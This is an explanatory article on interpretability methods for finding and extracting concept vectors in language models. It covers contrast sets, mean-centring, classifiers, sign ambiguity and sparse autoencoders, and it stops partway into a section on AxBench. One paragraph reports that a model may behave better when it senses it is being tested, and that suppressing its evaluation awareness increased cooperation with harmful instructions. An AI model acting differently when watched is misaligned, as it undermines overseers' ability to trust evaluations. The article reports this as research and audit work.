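# Finding, extracting and reversing concept vectors in neural networks

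## Activations, directions and the claim that a concept has one

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from the internal states of a neural network and label with a concept, such as calm, truthfulness or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people instead of being accurate). Researchers measure how far the network's internal state extends along the vector while the network processes a text, and take a high value as a sign that the concept is present. They also add the vector to the internal state, or take it away, to see how the output changes. The technique belongs to interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and most current work is on large language models.

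Finding, extracting and reversing concept vectors all depend on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Researchers mean at least two different things by this, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the other.

### How a transformer turns a token into an activation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first step is a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of numbers, its embedding. After that come the layers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a series of additions. A layer takes the current list of numbers for a token, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the list. The running total is the residual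 stream. After layer ℓ it equals

x_ℓ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_ℓ

where x₀ is the token's embedding and each f is what one layer added. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes for one token at one layer, and in most of the studies that matter here it is the value of the residual stream at that point.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, even though both started from the same embedding. The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 960 activations, one per token per layer. Each activation contains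 hundreds of numbers in a small model and can contain tens of thousands in a large one.

It would be convenient if the 412th number in the list stood for something. There is no particular reason why it should. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before with different numbers in every position. A direction survives this treatment, in the sense that it rotates along with everything else, and so researchers mostly look for directions. (The MLPs contain individual neurons, which are a separate matter. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that the field gave up on reading those too early.)

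### Directions and projections

For a small example, let the activation be (3, 1, 2) and let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector u is a unit vector, meaning its length is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The projection of the activation on u is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6

So the activation extends 2.6 units along u. An activation at a right angle to u would have a projection of 0, and one at a wider angle would have a negative projection. Adding twice u to the activation gives (4.2, 2.6, 2), whose projection is 4.2 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4.6. The projection has increased by exactly 2, and the third number is unchanged because u has a zero there.

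A vector's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. The vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have the same direction, and (−0.6, −0.8, 0) has the opposite one.

The same calculation works with thousands of numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then ran a large collection of other documents through the model and projected its activations onto each vector. Text that illustrated an emotion gave high projections on that emotion's vector. For most of their results, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

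*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In one study of concepts including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, they were clearest at layer 15 of 28. The main theoretical results explaining why directions should exist apply only to the last layer, a mismatch the survey lists as an open problem.

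### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction could carry a meaning is older than transformers. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the embedding of "king" minus the embedding of "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so a single gender vector leads from either male word to its female counterpart. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), Alain and Bengio (2016) showed that linear methods could pick out features such as cats or dogs increasingly well in the deeper layers of vision models. Kim and colleagues (2018) used linear classifiers to obtain what they called concept activation vectors for image models. Turner and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, adding vectors to language models' activations to turn negative sentiment positive. Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced the name representation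 engineering for the wider programme of reading and controlling models through their internal representations.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like these. In the version that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out, an activation h is simply the sum of one vector for each concept that it encodes:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Even if this is right, a projection onto one concept's vector can also reflect other concepts. Suppose another concept has the vector (1, 0, 0). A text containing only that concept would still project at 0.6 on u, because the two vectors are not orthogonal. Garg and colleagues therefore treat "features are linearly embedded" and "features can be linearly decoded" as separate claims.

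By Lee and colleagues' count on Google Scholar, 11 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 did in 2025. Their complaint, a fair one, is that this literature has not consistently treated the hypothesis as something that could turn out to be false. To see what would make it false, it helps to split it. The weak form holds that some concepts can be read off along a direction: at some layer, projections on that direction separate texts with the concept from texts without it. The strong form adds that the model itself uses the direction, so that later layers compute from it and the output depends on the result. Lee and colleagues call these representation formation and representation use. (Readers will also meet another usage. In Smith's 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, "weak" means that some or many features have linear representations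 and "strong" means that all or nearly all do.)

To make the weak form testable, Lee and colleagues propose fixing a model, a layer, a concept, a collection of texts and a tolerance for error, ε. The claim is then that some linear readout, Wh + b, predicts whether the concept is present with an average error of at most ε. For a yes-or-no concept, W amounts to one direction and b sets the cutoff. If the best such readout has an average error above ε, the claim is false for that combination. Without these details, a defender can always reply that the tested concept is not one of the "some" that the weak form covers.

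When a probe (here, a linear classifier) fails to read a concept from a network's activations, the hypothesis may still hold, because the network may represent the same information in different terms. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used probes to read the state of the board from the activations of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the probes instead had to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

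According to Lee and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map took the activation for a country to the activation for its capital quite faithfully. No such map worked for companies and their chief executives, though the models had learned both sets of facts well. So a model can give the right answer without storing the relation in a form that this kind of linear map can capture. Merullo and colleagues (2025) later found that the linear maps tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training text.

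Evidence against the strong form has to come from intervention. One changes the activation along the direction, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output changes as the concept would require. If it doesn't, even though the projection still separates texts well, that is evidence that the model does not use the direction. A single null result is not decisive, since the model may carry the same information in another token's activation, where later layers can still access it. High probe accuracy does not support the strong form.

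### Detection, control and meaning

Anyone who labels a vector with a concept therefore has three questions to answer. Does the vector detect the concept, meaning that projections onto it separate texts with the concept from texts without it? Does it control behaviour, meaning that adding it to the activations brings more of the concept into the output? Does it represent the concept itself, rather than something that usually occurs with it?

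Suppose that u, from the example above, is a vector for Arabic found by comparing Arabic and English texts. The average activation is (3, 1, 2) for the Arabic texts and (1, 0.5, 2) for the English ones, so these averages have projections of 2.6 and 1.0 onto u. If each text's activation is close to its language's average, a cutoff of 2 on the projection detects Arabic without error.

Suppose the part of the network that determines the output language reads activations along another direction, r = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The Arabic average projects onto r at 1.8 and the English average at 0.5, so r could also have been used to sort the texts. Adding 2u to the English average gives (2.2, 2.1, 2). The projection of this new vector on u is 3.0, higher than for real Arabic, so the detector classifies it as Arabic. But its projection on r is still 0.5, so the model continues in English.

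Even if u separates Arabic from English text perfectly, its meaning is still uncertain. Persian uses a version of the same script, so if u responds to the letters, Persian text will also project high on it. Comparing Arabic with English could not show this. Smith makes a similar point, also using Arabic. A feature that only classifies the letters of the alphabet would differ a lot from one that is also sensitive to grammar, though both might look like "Arabic" features at first glance. Smith thinks the meaning of a feature lies in how the network uses it, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. On that view, even a long list of texts that activate a feature would not be enough to determine what it represents.

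*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) notes that earlier work had already called such vectors "correlational" for this reason, and cites a proposal to treat them as hypotheses that still need a causal test.

There is also a mathematical reason to keep detection and control apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a vector for reading and a vector for adding are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose an engineer rewrites a network to double the first number in every activation and halve the weights that later layers apply to it. Leaving aside the normalisation steps of real transformers, the outputs stay the same. The activation (3, 1, 2) becomes (6, 1, 2). A vector for adding must now be (1.2, 0.8, 0) to have the effect that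 u had, while a vector for reading must be (0.3, 0.8, 0) to give the old value of 2.6. Both were u before the rewrite, but they now point in different directions. Anyone who extracts a vector to detect a concept and then adds it to activations is assuming that the existing scale of the coordinates is the right one, and few papers defend this assumption.

Researchers can test detection and control one after the other. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Projections on the "blissful" vector, measured while the model processed the name of an activity, correlated with these scores at 0.71. This is some evidence of detection, but the activity along the vector may not have influenced the choices. They then added the vector at the activity's tokens and repeated the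 choices, and the scores of those activities rose by 212 points on average. This is good evidence of control. But both results would look much the same if the vector represented pleasantness in general, so the label "blissful" needs separate evidence.

Anthropic has also used interventions of this kind in auditing its models, because a model may behave better when it registers that it is being tested, and may do so without writing that it has noticed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives the growing amount of unwritten reasoning in newer models as a reason to inspect activations directly. According to the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited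 the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and ran its behavioural audits again. The result, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other evaluations. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than the ordinary tests suggest. Another possibility is that the representation helps the model recognise misuse, in which case inhibiting it damaged a safeguard that would also have worked outside the tests. As thezvi remarks, it should not be so difficult to find out which explanation is right.

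## Choosing the texts that define the concept

In the example above, replacing the English texts with Persian ones would keep most of the script out of the vector for Arabic, because both groups would then use much the same letters and the subtraction would largely cancel them out.

The two groups of texts, with the concept and without it, are the contrast set. Most researchers compute the vector as a difference-in-means: the average activation on the texts with the concept minus the average on the baseline texts. Anything that both groups contain to the same degree cancels. Anything that differs between them on average stays in, whether or not the researchers had it in mind. For this reason Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, treat the construction of the contrast as a central problem of the whole technique. (Other ways of computing the vector start from the same texts,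 so they inherit the problem.)

### The component that all activations share

Without a baseline, the average activation on texts about love works badly as a love vector, because a language model's activations do not centre on zero. They share a large component that has little to do with what any particular text is about.

ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. To see what each average contained, ojorgensen used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to find the tokens that it promotes. The top seven tokens were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Subtracting the model's average activation over a sample of training text changed this completely. Fantasy now gave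 "Elven", "warrior" and "enchantment", and science fiction gave "cosmic", "interstellar" and "asteroids".

This subtraction is called mean-centring, and a small example shows its effect. Suppose the shared component is (20, 0, 0), fantasy adds (0, 1, 0) and sport adds (0, 0, 1). The two averages are then (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. For these averages it is 400/401, or about 0.998. After the shared component is subtracted, it is 0.

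It is unclear why models have this component, but ojorgensen guesses that it helps them represent degrees of a concept. Transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so an activation made up only of half a unit of love would become identical to one made up of five units. Adding the same large fixed component to both makes them point in different directions, so they remain distinct after rescaling.

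Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the activation at one token of a text with the concept as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

where f is the concept, αᵢ is how strongly it is present, b is the shared component and vᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that activation. Over a large set of texts the peculiarities should average out to zero, which leaves αf + b, with α the average strength. The average over ordinary training text is roughly b, and subtracting it leaves the concept. When the researchers used such vectors to make GPT-J-6B perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, though it did not help at every layer.

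Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual texts, but not the features they all share. If ChatGPT wrote all the texts about love as short stories, f will also include the features of a ChatGPT short story, and mean-centring will not remove them.

### An opposite, neutral text or many concepts

Subtracting one average from another removes the component they share, so all the common designs do this. They differ in what else the baseline removes and in which of the baseline's own features enter the vector with a minus sign.

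Turner and colleagues made their love vector in 2023 by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". ojorgensen writes out the terms:

(love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate

Subtracting hate from love gives a vector that contains both more love and less hate. These are the same change only if hate is the negative of love, which is not guaranteed. Suppose love is (1, 0) and hate is (0, 1), so the vector is (1, −1). An indifferent text at (0, 0) and a text full of both love and hate at (1, 1) then both project to zero. The subtraction also removes everything that love and hate have in common, such as strong feeling about another person. Some concepts have no opposite to subtract. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) point out in *The Pain Axis* that being free of pain is different from being calm or cheerful.

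Neutral text avoids the search for an opposite. But a text about pain is also a text about something unpleasant, and neutral text does not cancel that:

(pain + unpleasantness + centre) − centre = pain + unpleasantness

A fear vector with the same baseline will also contain unpleasantness, so it will resemble the pain vector even if the model represents pain and fear quite separately. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore compared sentences about five kinds of pain (physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive) with five kinds of control sentence. The controls described fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world, bodily sensations without pain, and neutral facts.

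How much this changes is easy to work out in an idealised case. Let every component have length 1 and stand at a right angle to the others, and let three of the five controls be unpleasant. With neutral text as the baseline for both, the pain and fear vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, all of it due to unpleasantness. Subtracting the average of the five controls from pain removes three-fifths of the unpleasantness and also subtracts a fifth of the fear. The pain vector becomes

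pain + 0.4 unpleasantness − 0.2 fear − 0.2 of each other control's own component

and its similarity to the fear vector falls to 0.12. In a later version of their study, Tagliabue and colleagues measured both cases. As Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reports, the similarity was 0.58 with neutral text as the baseline for both vectors and 0.12 with their original design. (The match is closer than my invented components deserve.) A low similarity between pain and fear is thus weak evidence that the model keeps the two apart, since the choice of baseline produced much of it.

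Researchers who want vectors for a whole family of concepts can use the average of the family as the baseline. ojorgensen's sports stories illustrate the advantage. After mean-centring, their top tokens included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which could come from any dramatic story. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres instead gave "applause", "cheering", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". With n concepts, the vector for concept k is

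v_k = c_k − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/n

and everything that all the texts share has gone.

When the baseline is the average over a list of concepts, each vector depends on what is in the list. If two-thirds of the emotions in a list are unpleasant, and pleasant emotions score +1 and unpleasant ones −1, the average pleasantness is −0.33. Subtracting it gives the vector for "happy" a pleasantness of 1.33 and the vector for "sad" −0.67, although the texts for both were equally far from neutral. Adding more cheerful words to the list would lower both values. The baseline also affects what reversing the vector adds, which is hate in Turner and colleagues' design and something much less definite in the other two.

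### Anthropic's recipe for emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues used the average of many concepts as their baseline. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 paragraph-length stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Because the topics were the same for every emotion, subtracting the baseline should largely remove the effect of topics such as weddings or job interviews. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion was present.

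According to Barenholtz, the prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms and required the writer to convey the emotion through what the character does, says, thinks and senses. Without this rule, the vector for "desperate" might do little more than detect the word "desperate".

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each story's tokens, starting from the 50th. The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, and the opening words often don't convey an emotion yet. Including those tokens would dilute the average with scene-setting. Next, the researchers averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. This removes what the averages have in common, including anything typical of Claude's stories in general or of characters who feel something.

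The resulting vectors sometimes still responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough of these to account for 50% of the variance and projected them out of each emotion vector. If u₁ to u_k are the components, each of length 1, the new vector is

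v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (u_k·v)u_k

If neutral text varies mainly along (1, 0, 0), projecting out that direction turns an emotion vector of (2, 3, 1) into (0, 3, 1). The neutral transcripts contain little emotion, so their largest variations must concern something else, perhaps topic or format, and a good emotion vector should not depend on those. The projection smoothed out some of the fluctuation from one token to the next, though the main findings held without it. It could also remove some of the emotion itself. For example, if neutral transcripts vary in how unhurried they are, part of "calm" may lie along one of the removed directions.

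The researchers accept that some confounds from the stories probably remain in the vectors, but they have some evidence that these do not dominate. On the original stories, the vectors responded mostly to the passages that express or imply the emotion, and vectors from dialogues gave similar results. Still, Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors contain what Claude associates with each emotion. This is partly intended, since the aim is to find the model's own concepts. But if Claude often puts sad characters beside a rainy window, the "sad" vector will partly represent rain, and averaging over 1,200 stories will not remove it.

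### Vectors from personas and from single words

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of texts for their persona vectors, which represent character traits. A language model takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that a chat model receives before the conversation), questions likely to bring out the trait, and instructions for scoring the answers.

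*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes one rerun in detail. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of prompts, each with one prompt encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions under every prompt, producing 400 responses, and each response was scored for how much of the trait it showed. The researchers kept responses to encouraging prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to discouraging prompts only if they scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, then over the responses in each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. This filter removes responses in which the model ignored the prompt, but the groups can still differ in other ways, such as sycophantic answers also being longer or more excited.

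This makes the procedure easy to repeat for many traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 of them, including "speculative" and "acerbic". The results also seem to depend fairly little on which model writes the prompts. In *PERSONA* (2026), prompts written by larger models produced vectors that steered Llama-3-8B slightly better. The baseline remains vague. A prompt that discourages sycophancy might produce ordinary candour or rudeness, and the vector will differ accordingly. *The Assistant Axis* describes the second prompt in each pair as suppressing the trait, whereas *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one that elicits the opposite, so the same recipe covers two of the designs above.

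A persona vector comes from responses in which the model acts out a description, so it may not capture the disposition behind the model's choices. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) compares nine ways of extracting a vector for risk-taking. Vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people, including one made with Chen and colleagues' recipe, often changed how four models answered questionnaires but never reliably changed how they played two gambling games. Vectors from the models' own choices in the games strongly affected play but had little effect on the questionnaire answers. Both kinds could be labelled "risk-taking", and I think this is the clearest evidence that the choice of texts, more than the label, determines which vector one extracts.

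The cheapest recipe needs only one prompt per concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which follows a procedure of Lindsey's from 2025, uses the prompt "Tell me about {word}" with a word such as "bread", "justice" or "orchids". The vector is the activation at the last token of this prompt minus the average activation at the same place for 100 unrelated common nouns:

v = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about {baseline word}")

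Every prompt contains the request for information, so subtracting the baseline removes it. The baseline words are common nouns, so the vector for an unusual or abstract word will also include its rarity or abstractness. A vector made from a single prompt keeps that prompt's peculiarities too, since there are no other prompts to average them out.

The 500 vectors that the researchers extracted from Gemma3-27B show some sign of such a leftover. The direction along which they vary most, which accounts for 18.4% of their variance, is almost the same as one that promotes "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous". The researchers suggest that it reflects something like confidence. I suspect the prompt is partly responsible. A request to be told about something may lead the model to represent how much information it has, and it will have more hard facts about garlic than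 about irony. Stories involving garlic and irony might not produce this difference.

### Artefacts of the texts and how to remove them

Length is the easiest artefact to overlook. If the texts with the concept are systematically longer than those without it, the vector may partly encode how far into a text a token is. Wang and colleagues built their contrasts from lists of clue words and discarded any pair whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits, with the sentences in each pair matched in length, topic and syntax.

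Syntax needs the same care. The dataset of Tagliabue and colleagues includes the pain sentence "The knife slices into my finger" and the neutral sentence "The train enters the station". A contrast between just these two would also capture the fact that only the first mentions the speaker. They made one version of the dataset with a rigid template, matching the verbs and length and changing only one or two key words between categories, and another in freer language. But the vector from the template promoted words like "burning" and "excruciating", while the one from the freer version promoted "shame", "guilt" and "worthless". They mostly used the freer version because they wanted a concept of pain that was not just physical.

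In many contrast sets, each example is a question with two lettered answers. If the sycophantic answer is always (A), the vector will contain the difference between the letters A and B. Swapping the letters in half of the examples cancels this difference. The test of Claude's preferences among 64 activities also compared every pair in both orders, making 4,032 comparisons, so a general bias towards (A) could not favour one activity over another.

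The choice of token at which researchers read the activation can also affect the vector in unwanted ways. If they read it at the end of each sentence, and the sentences end in different words, those words will affect the vector. Tagliabue and colleagues ended every sentence with "I feel:", which gives all of them the same final token. But sentences about injuries that explicitly cause no pain projected higher than the other controls. The gap narrowed when they averaged over all the tokens instead. They suspect that the model had not fully processed the statement that there was no pain by the end of the sentence. Computing the vector at several positions, as *Persona Matters* does with the prompt average, the response average and the last prompt token, at least lets researchers check for such effects.

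Shared vocabulary is harder to remove. The words in a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest can indicate desperation even if "desperate" never appears. Barenholtz tested this on stories about twelve emotions from an independent rerun of Anthropic's prompt, after stories that named an emotion had been removed. Instead of the language model's activations, he used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it usually occurs with. He averaged these over each story, which ignores word order and context. The resulting emotion vectors still reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. (The AUC is the probability that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

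This shows that banning the emotion word is not enough to rule out that Claude's emotion vectors contain only vocabulary. Barenholtz had neither Claude's activations nor the original stories, so the result does not establish that they do. A better control keeps the words nearly constant and changes the meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors this way on a message about taking Tylenol in which only the dose changed, from safe to dangerous. The vectors' activations changed with the dose, which would be hard to explain with averaged word vectors. Building a whole contrast set this way is harder. For a vector from "treasury" to "bank", Wang and colleagues gave both sides the clues "money" and "finance", so these cancel, but "teller" and "account" still appear only on the "bank" side.

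When the texts cannot be matched, researchers can make separate vectors for the suspected artefacts and project them out. Kocielnik and colleagues studied risk-taking with a game in which each extra card brings more reward and more risk. One of their risk-taking prompts told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so a vector from it might simply push the model towards large numbers. After they projected out twelve possible shortcuts, including words for quantity, the vectors from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on the models' play, compared with 74% for the vectors from the models' own choices.

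## Computing the vector from the activations

Researchers run a contrast set through the model and record one activation per text, which gives them two groups of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then use a rule, called an estimator, to turn these points into one vector. Some estimators measure how the average activation changes when the concept is present, while others find the direction that best separates the two groups. The resulting vectors often differ, sometimes by a lot, even when they are computed from the same activations.

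### Difference-in-means and linear classifiers

Difference-in-means requires the least work. If m₊ and m₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, the vector is

v = m₊ − m₋

The difference between the two averages ignores how individual texts are spread around them, which can make it a poor detector. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The activations average (0, 0) for the baseline texts and (2, 0) for the texts with the concept. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so a text with an unusually high first number tends to have a high second number too.

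Difference-in-means gives (2, 0), and the natural cutoff is where the first number equals 1, halfway between the two groups' averages. This cutoff is one standard deviation from each average, so it classifies 84% of texts correctly if the groups are equally large and the variation follows a normal distribution.

Linear discriminant analysis takes the spread into account by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variances and covariances within the groups:

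w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

For this example, w = (2/0.36, −1.6/0.36), or about (5.6, −4.4), where 0.36 is 1 − 0.8². This vector is 39 degrees away from the mean difference, and it classifies 95% of texts correctly.

A baseline text with the activation (1.5, 1.5) shows where the improvement comes from. Difference-in-means misclassifies it because its first number is above 1. But its second number is also high, which suggests that noise has raised both. Its discriminant score is 1.5 × 5.56 − 1.5 × 4.44, or about 1.7, which is well below the cutoff of 5.56, so the discriminant classifies it correctly.

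Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, gets to a similar place by trial and error. It models the probability that a text contains the concept as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the activation, and adjusts w and b until the texts with the concept get probabilities near 1 and the others near 0. The weights w then serve as the vector. With normal noise and the same covariance in both groups, as here, they approach the direction of the discriminant as the number of texts grows.

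A real model's activations usually have far more dimensions than there are texts in the contrast set. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used 400 prompts per concept for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers. Their covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from only 400 prompts has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. In the example, adding 1 brings the discriminant to within 22 degrees of the mean difference, and adding a very large constant makes the two directions practically identical.

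The same shortage of data affects logistic regression. With so many dimensions, countless directions usually separate the training texts perfectly, and the weights can grow without limit. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights, and the resulting vector depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

### Classifier weights and what they mean

The concept does not affect the second number, which averages 0 in both groups. The discriminant's second weight is −4.4, but this weight only cancels noise in the first number. It does not mean that the concept lowers the second number.

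Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in 2014, and neuroscientists still use their correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates the point with two brain connections. The first equals a behavioural score minus some noise, and the second equals the noise alone. Adding them gives the score exactly, so the best predictor weights them equally, even though the second connection is unrelated to the behaviour.

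The correction turns the weights into what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern. As *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* sets out, one multiplies the weights by the covariance of the inputs and divides by the variance of the classifier's output. With s = w·x as that output,

a = Σₓw / var(s)

Here Σₓ is the covariance over all the texts together. In the example the first number has a variance of 2 over all the texts, because the difference between the groups adds 1. Before the division, the entries of the pattern are

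2 × 5.56 − 0.8 × 4.44 ≈ 7.6

0.8 × 5.56 − 1 × 4.44 = 0

The zero is correct, and the pattern has the same direction as the mean difference. The directions always match with two groups and an exact discriminant, because multiplying by the covariance cancels the inverse covariance in the discriminant. Difference-in-means therefore gives the pattern directly, without having to recover it from the classifier.

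The distinction also matters for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the average baseline activation produces the average activation for the concept. Adding the discriminant, scaled so that it also raises the first number by 2, gives (2, −1.6). Given how the two numbers vary together, only about 3% of real texts with the concept would have activations at least this unusual. Later layers might respond to how unusual the activation is as well as to the concept.

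### Estimators that leave the sign open

When the texts come in pairs, such as the same question with a sycophantic and a candid answer, researchers can apply principal component analysis to the differences. If dᵢ is the difference between the activations of pair i, the first component is the unit vector u that maximises

(u·d₁)² + (u·d₂)² + … + (u·dₙ)²

If u maximises the sum, so does −u, because the terms are squared. Which one is returned depends on the software, so a high projection onto a calm vector could indicate agitation.

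A bigger weakness is that the first component follows whatever varies most between pairs. If researchers pair the texts in the two-dimensional example at random, the first component is 19 degrees from the mean difference, on the opposite side from the discriminant, and classifies 78% of texts correctly. Many programs first subtract the average difference, which is the quantity the researchers want to find. This leaves only noise, so the component points along (1, 1) and accuracy falls to 70%. Closely matched pairs help because noise shared by both texts in a pair cancels.

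Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth without any labels. It takes a yes-or-no question and creates two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". After subtracting the average activation for each kind of answer, so that the words "yes" and "no" give nothing away, it trains a linear probe that assigns the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. The training minimises

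(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

over many questions. The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is true. The second prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

The loss is 0.01 whether the probe gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. A probe that detects falsehood therefore satisfies the objective just as well as one that detects truth. So does a probe for any other property that only one of the answers has, such as agreeing with an opinion the user expressed in the prompt.

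Choosing the vector's sign requires at least a few labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues project the training activations onto the vector, compute the correlation between the projections and the labels, and reverse the vector if the correlation is negative. They do this for all their estimators, though it never changes a difference-in-means vector, because texts with the concept always have a higher average projection onto it. If researchers instead keep whichever sign scores better on the test questions, even a useless direction will average 54% on 100 questions where guessing should give 50%.

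Choosing the sign this way only determines which direction detects the concept. Some vectors with the correct sign for detection still steer the model away from it.

### Vectors from gradients and sparse autoencoders

The estimators so far compute a vector from activations and only later find out what adding it does. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a software framework for steering, distinguish these from methods that learn the vector from its effect on the output. One starts with an arbitrary vector w, adds it to the activations while the model processes example responses that contain the concept, and calculates how a small change in each entry of w would affect the probability of those responses. One then changes w accordingly and repeats, leaving the model's own weights alone. The objective is to minimise

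−Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens; h + w)

where h is the activation and yₜ is each token of the response in turn. The sign is never in doubt, because adding w has to make these responses more likely. But anything that makes them more likely will do, including their length or a favourite phrase of whoever wrote them, and w need not resemble any difference that occurs naturally between activations.

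A sparse autoencoder needs no contrast set. Researchers train it on activations from ordinary text, and it learns to approximate each one as

x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where c is a constant vector and most of the strengths a are zero. Each feature j has two vectors. The encoder vector eⱼ determines from the activation how strong the feature is, and the decoder vector dⱼ is what the feature contributes to the sum. Researchers detect a concept with eⱼ and steer with dⱼ, so they need not assume that one vector can do both. The strengths cannot be negative, so the sign is fixed too.

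Finding the right feature is the hard part. A language model has usually labelled the features based on texts that activate them, and these labels can be wrong or too narrow. The autoencoder may also have split a concept across several features, or have no feature for it.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared these approaches on 500 concepts with two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the 144 training examples combined responses containing it, written by GPT-4o mini, with the Gemma models' ordinary responses as a baseline. The detection test also included harder negatives, which used an ambiguous word related to the concept in another sense.

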